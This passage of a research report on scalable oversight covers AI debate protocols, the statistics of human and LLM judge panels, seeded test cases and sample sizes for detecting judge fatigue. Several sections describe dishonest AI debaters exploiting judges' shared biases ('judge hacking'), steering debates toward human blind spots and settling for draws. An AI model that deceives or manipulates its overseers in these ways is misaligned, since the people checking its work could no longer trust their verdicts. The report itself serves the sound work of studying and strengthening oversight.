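These limits hold even if the rounds are not independent, as long as *c*, *e* and *a* are minimums that hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. A review can be too short or too long, because each extra check adds a chance to catch a false claim but also a chance to reject a true one.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, a correctly done check exposes 80% of false claims. The person gets the first check right 98.5% of the time and becomes 0.1 percentage points less reliable with each further check. The aim is to accept no more than 10% of false claims and reject no more than 20% of true ones. Any number of checks from two to eleven guarantees both. The person could accept as many as 21% of false claims after only one check, and might reject 22% of true ones after twelve.

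A judge needs many more checks when a mistake is hard to find. Suppose an AI system has planned a conference and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. There are 100 requirements to check, such as that no speaker has two talks at once, and the organiser picks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. The organiser would almost certainly get at least one of those checks wrong, and so could reject a good schedule.

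Checking every requirement once would be far quicker, but with a 1% chance of error on each, the organiser would get through all 100 without a mistake only 37% of the time. An opponent who had found the conflict could point to it, and the organiser would then have only one check to make.

Splitting up a task is also not always better than checking it in one go. The paper compares multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) in full with running five quick random tests of the AI system's answer. Under its assumptions, the full multiplication could let through up to 6.2% of wrong answers and the quick tests up to 3.3%. Halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication lowered its figure to 3.4%, close to the figure for the quick tests. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

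### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for Bob to attack an argument without knowing where its mistake is. Alice divides a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random for the next round, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument.

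Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If she is wrong, at most half do, so she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of those she listed as supportive, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a mislabelled one by picking from her list at random. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, Bob can object to her argument because a single mislabelled paper could change the result, and he would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

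Li and colleagues measure this fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob's chance of picking a false part of a false argument is at least 1/ρ. In the first example ρ is 4. If every part of an argument has to be true, ρ is the number of parts. The honest argument about surgical gloves has three linked steps, so its ρ is 3, which is within a limit of 4. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps would exceed the limit even if every step were right. The rule could therefore exclude many honest arguments, probably including the long ones about physics that Barnes and Christiano wrote out.

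If the debate goes *d* levels deep, Bob reaches a false final claim at least once in every ρ^*d* attempts on average. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 191 runs would give a 95% chance of exposing a false answer. Checking every final claim would take far more work, since there would be 970,299 of them if each claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it can only ask humans for verdicts.

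*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presented an earlier protocol for the same kinds of problem, but its guarantee held only on average over many questions, while Li and colleagues' holds for each question.

However, they treat the human judge's answer to a final claim as correct by definition. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice would get through all 191 runs only 15% of the time. Allowing Alice to lose a few runs would help but would also make lies harder to detect. If the judge also wrongly accepted 1% of false claims, a dishonest Alice might lose only 2.5% of runs, compared with 1% for an honest one. Telling the two apart reliably would take several hundred runs per question.

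### Trying it with people

Narrowing the debate is most promising when a debater can settle the dispute by pointing to a specific place, such as a line of code, two entries in a schedule or a definition in a contract. In the glove dispute, the judge's screen could show the question "Does 'equipment' include disposable items?" beside the definitions page, with the earlier rounds one click away. Before relying on the format, the organiser should test judges on final questions with known answers, because a judge who gets the final question wrong will also get the whole debate wrong.

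Judges also need a way to say that the debaters have not narrowed the dispute enough. If one side says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, a judge who has to give a verdict must guess. But as Barnes pointed out to Filan, a dishonest debater who is about to lose would be happy with a draw. The organiser should therefore track which debater's arguments tend to end without a clear final question, and send those cases to someone who has time to read the source.

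## Choosing judges and combining their verdicts

One person can spend eighteen minutes on a case, or three people can spend six minutes each and then vote. The experiments on length and time give little reason to expect that the extra twelve minutes would make one judge much more accurate. A vote among three people can be more accurate than a single judge, but only if the three tend to make different mistakes.

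### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose each of three judges is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 \approx 78\%$$

This is a small case of Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews along with later versions that use more realistic assumptions. If there are enough independent judges and each is right more than half the time, the majority is almost always right. But if three judges who are each right 70% of the time always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time.

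The third judge is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time in this example. Calling the third judge only then reduces the average number of readings from three to 2.42 without changing the verdicts.

The benefit of majority voting also depends on how accurate the judges are. Three independent judges who are each right 55% of the time reach only 57.5% together. The gain is largest, at almost ten points, when each is right about 79% of the time. Below 50%, voting lowers accuracy, so three judges who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35%. A majority vote can also be less accurate than its strongest judge alone. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, their majority is right 79% of the time.

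### Mistakes that judges share

Judges who read the same debate depend on the same debaters. If the honest debater in the glove dispute never quotes the definitions page, none of the judges will see it. Poor quotes contributed to two-thirds of the wrong debate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study, and adding judges would not have improved the quotes.

A long transcript probably makes this worse. People tend to skim in similar places, such as a dense passage or the last round, so they may all miss a weak step there. Nobody appears to have measured this with human panels. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that a jury of LLM judges became less reliable as the text got longer, so at least for LLMs, a panel does not cancel out the effect of length.

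A rhetorical trick can also mislead several judges at once. Suppose judges are right in 80% of ordinary debates, but in one debate out of five the dishonest side uses a trick that cuts this to 30%. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, a majority vote gives these results:

| | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debates | 80% | 90% | 97% |
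| Debates with the trick | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| All debates | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| If all mistakes were independent | 70% | 78% | 87% |

A larger panel is right more often on average, but less often in the debates with the trick. Adding still more judges barely raises overall accuracy, which peaks just below 81%. It then settles back to 80%, because a very large panel would get almost every ordinary debate right and almost every tricky one wrong. If training taught the dishonest side to use the trick every time, one judge would be right 30% of the time and a panel of seven only 13%.

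In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on overseeing AI systems, Voudouris (2026) proposed having juries of people judge debates and gave the same warning, that voting can amplify a bias the jurors share. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, calls for solutions to the underlying problem of judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's biases to win. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce judge hacking, but that adding jurors with the same bias would not.

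Irving notes in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that people may be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most debates towards those questions. Irving sketches a remedy that doesn't rely on more judges, in which the debater who attacks a claim may overrule the human answers to a small, limited share of questions. The other side can then win only with an argument that holds without those answers. The idea is untested, and an honest argument that needs all of its supporting answers would fail too.

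### What debate does for people with prior beliefs

Judges who start with the same belief may also make the same mistake. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones.

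GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each protocol.

| Judges' general view | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
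| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15 points for mainstream judges and by only 5 for sceptics, a gap that was not significant. But debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a consultant. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 61% of sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics were also more suspicious of the AI system.

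Debate also made judges' confidence more trustworthy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so with a single adviser they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

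The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that a person's general view of COVID-19 did not predict well which specific claims they would get wrong. Carro and colleagues tied specific claims to general beliefs much more closely. For each of ten scientific topics, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and then pairs of specific statements that fitted them. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that the government had only researched the idea and given up.

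Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the specific statements over three rounds. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep the judges' attention, so a whole debate had at most 600. They recruited about 690 people and analysed 507 decisions, one from each person they kept. These are the results by protocol:

| Protocol | People or groups | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
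|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two LLMs | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
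| Debate, then a weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

After correction for the number of tests, only the plain debate result and the two voting results were significant (p = 0.028 for each).

Of the 92 people in the plain debate condition, 19 gave up a wrong answer and 4 gave up a right one. Of the 80 in consultancy, 16 gave up a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

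The headline gain of 16 points is probably too high. People in the two discussion conditions read the same kind of debate before they talked to anyone, and they gained 11 and 4 points from it. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about 10 points.

Debate improved accuracy most among people with mistaken general beliefs, but they remained less accurate than people with correct ones. In the plain debate condition, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% in the first group and from 62% to 70% in the second, though the first group also had more room to improve. A panel of people who all share the mistaken belief would therefore still be wrong more often than right.

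### Counting and weighting votes

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards by grouping three people who had read the same debate, so the members never met. For the weighted vote, they added up the confidence scores of the judges who chose each answer, and the answer with the higher total won. If two judges chose "yes" with confidence scores of 40 and 50, and one chose "no" with 95, the verdict was "no".

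The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% compares a weighted vote before the debate with one after it, so most of the rise comes from the debate. A comparison with single judges after the debate better shows what voting adds. Those judges were right about 59% of the time in the experiments that supplied the groups. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 63%, almost exactly what the simple majority achieved. Weighting the votes gave the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 for the simple majority, and that difference is too small to show that weighting helps.

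Voting also widened the accuracy gap between people with correct and mistaken general beliefs. Groups in which most members had a correct belief were right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 70% for individuals with that belief. Groups in which most had a mistaken belief were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for individuals.

Adding confidence scores is also a crude way to combine them. Suppose one judge is 90% sure of "no" and two are 60% sure of "yes", and all three are well calibrated and independent. Adding the percentages favours "yes" by 120 to 90. But the first judge's odds are 9 to 1 for "no", and the other two judges' combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, for "yes". Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 for "no", so "no" is about 80% likely to be right. This calculation requires probabilities, but Carro and colleagues' scale ran from "not at all confident"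 to "extremely confident".

UK AISI distinguishes between giving less weight to an unsure verdict and giving less weight to a judge whose confidence is usually misleading. An organiser can do the first straight away, but needs a record of the judge's verdicts on cases with known answers to do the second.

An organiser can also use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need a second judge. In Carro and colleagues' data, individual verdicts were right about 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when confidence was at least 75. The organiser could accept those high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a panel. The benefit will be limited, though, because a panel adds little when each judge is close to guessing.

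### Letting judges discuss the case

In the human discussion condition, two to four judges chatted online for 3 to 10 minutes after recording their own verdicts. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Six people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and seven from the right answer to a wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the mixed condition, each person discussed the question with two LLMs, one arguing for each answer, without being told what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by 5 points here too.

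A short discussion therefore made judges surer without making them noticeably more accurate. An organiser who rechecks cases when confidence falls below a threshold will then recheck fewer of them, even though about as many verdicts are wrong. Judges should record a verdict and a confidence score before anyone talks. Discussion may still help when one judge has found a quote that the others missed, but sending them the quote is quicker.

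### Panels of LLM judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of LLM judges, which behaved differently from the human panels. The researchers told each LLM judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, and in each panel one belief had one more judge than the other. The majority held the false belief in half the panels, so accuracies near 50% largely result from this design.

With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate did not significantly improve accuracy under majority or weighted voting. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

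Much of what happened in discussion was conformity. When the copies did not have to agree, a judge in the minority changed sides 25% of the time, and a judge in the majority 8%. When they had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (26% against 18%), so better arguments alone do not explain the changes.

Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Variety among the judges did help, as discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of mixed models from 58% to 64%. These judges differed both in model and in invented personal background, so it is unclear which difference helped.

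Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which another AI judge had been confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of a three-LLM jury was the same wrong answer. (A few of these may be mistakes in the answer key.) In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. Panels of people may be more varied, but not if everyone comes from the same recruitment pool and has passed the same test.

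### What screening removes

Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. Choosing good judges therefore matters more in consultancy, where there is only one adviser and the judge has to find the missing evidence.

Judges can be chosen by testing candidates on cases with known answers and keeping the best, but luck strongly affects scores on a short test. Suppose 30 candidates are all right 75% of the time and each judges 20 debates. The top ten will score about 85% on average, then fall back to about 75% on the next set of cases, so their accuracy on the screening test should never count as a result. Because a long test is expensive, it is more realistic to use a short one to remove people who are clearly guessing than to rank those who remain.

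When the correct answers aren't known, an organiser can select judges who agree with the others, as Khan and colleagues partly did. This removes careless judges, whose verdicts are erratic, but it can also remove someone who disagrees for a good reason. If eight of ten candidates skip the definitions page and two read it, the two who read it will look unreliable. The remaining judges will agree with each other more often, but this may be because they share a blind spot rather than because they judge well. Asking judges to explain their verdicts in writing, as Khan and colleagues also did, gives the two careful readers a chance to show what they noticed.

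Excluding weak judges from an experiment can also change its conclusion. If Carro and colleagues had kept only people with correct general beliefs, accuracy after the debate would have been 70% instead of 58%, but the gain from debate would have been about 9 points instead of 16. The judging would have looked better and the protocol less useful. The experiment would also have provided no evidence about the people for whom debate might fail, who are the ones that matter if debate stops working below some threshold of ability.

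Attention checks raise a similar problem. Carro and colleagues excluded people who failed a question about the debate or finished very quickly, along with some at random to balance the two belief groups. These exclusions are reasonable for studying how debate affects people who read it, but an organisation that hires judges without such checks will get inattentive ones too. If attentive judges are right 88% of the time and a quarter of the workforce guesses, average accuracy is 78.5%. Researchers should report results with and without the excluded people.

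### What training might add

No published debate experiment appears to have compared trained and untrained judges on the same debates, so how much training helps is unknown. Khan and colleagues both trained and screened their judges, and Michael and colleagues gave all their judges feedback on their verdicts.

Training seems most likely to help with things a newcomer could not know, such as how the software marks a verified quote or why an adviser may be arguing for a wrong answer. Practice cases with the answer revealed could also show judges how often they are wrong when they feel sure. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning half of the new judges to training. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would take about 900 verdicts from each half, and more if each person judges many cases.

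Training could also make judges more alike. If a course teaches everyone to favour the side with more verified quotes, a debater can win with many verified but irrelevant ones, and every member of a panel will make the same mistake. In some practice cases, the wrong side should therefore have more quotes, or a more confident tone, than the right side.

A panel should ideally include people with different kinds of knowledge. A buyer, a lawyer and a nurse would probably misread the glove contract in different ways. Half of the judges should see the debaters in the opposite order, so that a preference for the first speaker does not bias all the verdicts in the same direction. The organiser can also run a second debate on the same question with a different judge. Running AI debaters costs little compared with paying a judge, and a second debate may bring out the quote that was missing from the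 first. If the two verdicts conflict, a third judge can read both transcripts.

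## Checking that the judging holds up

An organisation that uses judges rarely learns whether a verdict was right, so accuracy could fall for months without anyone noticing. The most direct safeguard is to mix seeded cases, which have known answers, into a judge's ordinary work without telling the judge which ones they are.

Other fields already test people with planted cases whose answers are known. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Along with real patients' samples, clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. AI companies have let outsiders plant failures to test their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review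 what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, those people review about 50 records of agent activity a week. If one in ten were planted, collecting 100 results would take 20 weeks.

### Building the test cases

The company with the 400-page supply contract could pay a lawyer to read it once, write 40 questions and determine the correct answers. AI debaters would then argue each question the same way they argue real ones. Old cases can also serve as test questions if later events settled the answer.

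Judges should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If judges spend longer on seeded cases than on ordinary ones, they have probably learned to recognise them.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-generated annotations containing four types of planted error. When spotting the error required a conceptual understanding of the annotation rules, accuracy was only 31%, a weakness that a test with only easier errors would have missed.

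In debates, the correct answer should belong to the first speaker in half the seeded cases. With a single adviser, the organiser can run the same question twice, having the adviser argue for the right answer before one judge and the wrong answer before another. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) recommend a measure based on this comparison. If judges believe the adviser 80% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, they provide some protection against wrong advice. They provide none if they believe it 90% of the time in both cases, even though they would usually be right if the adviser were usually honest.

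When judges accept or reject single answers, the organiser needs to count false alarms as well as missed faults. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two in a standard measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work:

$$d' = z(\text{share of faults caught}) - z(\text{share of sound answers rejected})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose judges catch 85% of faults in the morning and reject 10% of sound answers, which gives a *d*′ of 2.3. In the afternoon they catch only 70% of faults. If they now reject 3.6% of sound answers, *d*′ is still 2.3, and they have only become more willing to accept answers. If they still reject 10%, *d*′ has fallen to 1.8, and they have become worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones. In Gan and Gan's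 example, 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give *d*′ a standard error of about 0.25, so tests of that size would often miss a fall from 2.3 to 1.8.

### Finding the cause

Seeded cases can show that accuracy is low. To find out why, the organiser has to vary the suspected cause at random and keep everything else the same.

| Suspected cause | What to vary at random |
|---|---|
| Length | Show the full debate or only its first round |
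| Time limit | Keep the limit or remove it |
| Fatigue | Place the same seeded case early or late in the session |
| Channel | Give the same arguments as text or as a recording |

The organiser can vary two of these at once, since each verdict then counts towards both comparisons. To measure fatigue, the organiser should fix the session length in advance and compare each judge's late verdicts with their early ones. Otherwise, the late verdicts will come mostly from judges who chose to keep going, who may differ from those who stopped.

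Repeat judgments, in which two people judge the same debate, can help check the judging when nobody knows the right answer. If two judges are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of cases. If accuracy falls to 80%, agreement falls to 68%. Agreement is a weaker test than accuracy, though, because tired judges who all start to favour the first speaker may agree more often even as their accuracy falls.

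### Reading the warning signs

| Warning sign | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts get faster | Practice, tiredness, rushing or easier cases | Random case order rules out easier cases. Steady accuracy on seeded cases points to practice. If accuracy falls, give some judges a break at random: tired judges should recover, while rushing judges probably won't |
| Verdicts drift to one side | Tired judges, a change in the cases, or debaters who have learned what wins | If the drift also appears on seeded cases with balanced answers, the mix of cases isn't the cause. If it appears late in sessions but not early, suspect tiredness |
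| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | Familiarity with the task, discussion between judges, or more persuasive debaters | Mix in old debates that the judges haven't seen. If confidence has risen on those too, the judges have changed. If it has risen only on new debates, the debaters probably have |

Reading times are easy to log but hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues treated reading faster than 400 words a minute as implausible. At that speed, a 900-word debate takes two and a quarter minutes. Slower readers may not be reading carefully either. In *Bias in the Loop*, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong, although those who spent longest on the annotation overall were more accurate.

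A drift toward favoring one speaker is much easier to detect than a general decline in accuracy. Suppose judges start at 90% accuracy whichever side is right. Later they are right 95% of the time when the first speaker has the correct answer and 75% of the time when the second speaker does. Detecting the 5-point fall in overall accuracy would take about 680 verdicts from each period, while detecting the 20-point gap between the two kinds of case would take about 50 verdicts of each kind.

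Long runs of the same verdict are another sign of inattention. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the later batches, where agreement between them also fell most steeply. Some long runs are normal, since a judge who picks each side half the time, in random order, will produce about one run of five or more in every 32 verdicts.

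Higher confidence may indicate better accuracy only up to a point, so the link needs checking at each level of confidence. In Carro and colleagues' data, raising the minimum confidence from 75 to 85 out of 100 improved accuracy by one percentage point and left only 28% of the verdicts. More ratings above 85 would therefore give an organiser little reason to expect better judging.

### How many verdicts a test needs

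To compare two conditions with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of verdicts needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. For a fall from 85% to 80%,

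$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1275 + 0.16)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% takes about 250 judgments per condition. Detecting a fall half that size takes nearly four times as many.

Suppose 20 judges each decide 30 cases a day, and three of the 30 are seeded, giving 60 seeded verdicts a day. Detecting the smaller fall requires 900 of these from early in sessions and 900 from late in sessions, which would take 30 working days to collect. The larger fall requires only 500 in total, or just over eight days. A single judge would need 600 working days to detect the smaller fall. Seeded cases are therefore good for checking the judges as a group, but only a very large decline will show up in one judge's results.

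The judges can share the same 90 seeded debates, with each debate coming early for half of them and late for the other half. Comparing early and late verdicts on the same debate also reduces the number of verdicts needed, because much of the variation in verdicts comes from some debates being harder than others. If the two verdicts differ in correctness only 15% of the time, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point fall, or 940 verdicts instead of 1,800.

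Checking judges by having them repeat judgments takes more verdicts than checking them against known answers. Detecting the corresponding fall in agreement, from 74.5% to 68%, takes about 760 pairs of verdicts per condition, or 1,520 verdicts.

### What earlier studies could have detected

Suppose each researcher had sorted the verdicts into a fresh half and a tired half. The last column below gives the smallest fall in accuracy that this comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting:

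| Study | Verdicts | Average cases per judge | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debates | 154 | 22, over seven months | 16 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, debates | 448 | 13 | 12 points |
| Khan and colleagues, main experiment | 953 | 45, over four weeks | 7 points |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 1 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | 1 | None |

(The number of cases per judge includes consultancies.) These figures are generous because they assume that tired judges gave half of the verdicts, which is unlikely with such light workloads.

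Even a published null result from a study of this size would therefore be only weak evidence against a fatigue effect. If tiredness lowered accuracy by 5 points, a comparison of two halves of Michael and colleagues' human debates would have had only about a 14% chance of detecting it. Someone who began 50% sure of such an effect should still be about 48% sure after a null result. Nobody reported this comparison, so the lack of a reported fatigue effect in these studies is even weaker evidence that judges don't tire.

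Small samples also limit the findings researchers did report. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a conventionally "medium" effect, which is a difference of about 25 percentage points between two groups when accuracy is near 50%. They recruited far more people, but had only about 90 in each of their two single-judge debate conditions. Accuracy in those conditions was almost identical, but the data were also compatible with a gap of 13 to 15 points in either direction.

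### Replacing the judges with models

LLM judges could supply thousands of verdicts in an afternoon. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was a large early study that used them in place of human judges. It covered 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images, and required about five million calls to language models. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

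Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. When the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, every judge except Gemma 7B was also more accurate with debate than unaided, but giving the judge the text worked better still. On most other tasks, judges did only a little better with debate than unaided, or no better. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

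Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation. They suspect that their models were poor judges partly because developers train models to answer questions directly rather than to weigh debates. If so, using models as judges may explain some of the disappointing results, and human judges might have gained more.

Khan and colleagues tested people and LLM judges under the same protocols, which shows what the substitution can get right and wrong:

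| | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate added 28 points to unaided accuracy for both human and LLM judges, but its lead over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for LLM judges. An experimenter using only LLM judges would have ranked the protocols correctly but reported a lead more than twice as large as the one for people. Using LLM judges in place of people can also get the direction of debate's effect wrong. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people but made some models less accurate.

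More recent comparisons also find partial agreement. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), people and models rated debate speeches. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the strong models tended to give lower scores. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated, with an LLM, experiments that researchers had earlier run on court judges. The LLM applied precedent more accurately than the judges had, and its decisions closely matched those of a group of students. A model can therefore do a task well and still be a poor guide to how the people who normally do it will decide.

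Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how well 32 models together could reproduce the spread of many people's answers to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On three sets of questions, the models did only as well as two to four randomly chosen human answers. The models shared so many errors that, by the researchers' estimate, even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than about four human answers.

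### Why models can't stand in for tired or listening judges

A model normally starts every case in the same state, so judging 49 cases doesn't affect its fiftieth verdict, whereas a person reaches the fiftieth case of the day after several hours of work. An experimenter could leave the previous 49 debates in the model's input, which might well lower its accuracy. But that would measure how well the model handles long inputs, and clearing the input would remove the effect immediately. It wouldn't show how long a person can concentrate or whether a ten-minute break helps.

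Instructing the model to act tired doesn't help either. Rahman and colleagues gave LLM judges personas that matched their human participants' age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. A persona can specify what someone believes, but a model instructed to act tired can only imitate what it has learned about tired people. If what it has learned is wrong, the experiment's results will contain the same error.

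Human judges are also needed to measure how much speech lowers accuracy and how much of that loss an on-screen transcript restores. A model given a transcript reads instead of listening. A model given audio can still draw on the whole recording when it decides, while a person has to remember the wording of a quote from three minutes earlier.

LLM judges are more useful for preparing a human test. They can find ambiguous questions and debates in which the honest side never quotes the key passage. Liu and colleagues screened their manipulated debates with six models so that they didn't collect human verdicts on manipulations that had no effect on any model. However, the screening may also have removed some manipulations that would have worked on people.

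### When automated checks save human labels

Human checks are expensive. Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than a thousand hours giving verdicts. One way to save money is to have an LLM judge mark many answers, then correct for its mistakes using a smaller set of human labels (people's decisions on whether particular answers are right). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out when this saves money.

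Let *s* be the share of right answers that the LLM judge accepts, *a* the share of wrong answers it accepts, and *q* the share of all answers it accepts. The true share of right answers is then

$$\theta = \frac{q - a}{s - a}$$

Suppose the LLM judge accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 84% of answers overall. The true accuracy is then (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. But the organiser needs human labels to estimate the first two rates, and any error in those estimates carries over into the result. The closer the two rates are, the larger the resulting error.

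If LLM verdicts are free and unlimited, the number of human labels needed without the LLM judge, divided by the number needed with it, is

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-a)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{a(1-a)}\right]^2}$$

In the example, η is 0.65. The LLM judge assesses 88% of the answers correctly, yet using it takes about 50% more human labels than checking a random sample directly. If it accepted only 20% of wrong answers, its overall accuracy would rise by just four points, to 92%, but η would be 1.39 and using the judge would take 28% fewer human labels than checking directly.

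Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the 56 pairings, 6 reduced the number of human labels needed on the text-only set, and none did on the set with images. Even these results are optimistic, because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to estimate *s* and *a*.

Paying for the LLM verdicts reduces the benefit further. The six successful pairings each saved money only if a human label cost more than a certain amount: $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55. A six-minute verdict from someone earning $20 an hour costs $2, so four of the six would save money.

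*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that an LLM judge no more accurate than the systems it evaluates can never reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to scalable oversight, which is meant for cases where the system under review is at least as capable as any model available to check it.

A more dependable way to reduce the number of checks is to choose which answers people check. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and checked a random sample from each confidence band. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands got more checks, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. Random sampling without bands would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so sampling larger bands more heavily needed roughly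 a fifth fewer labels for the same error. The method works even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated, because it uses the confidence only to group the answers.

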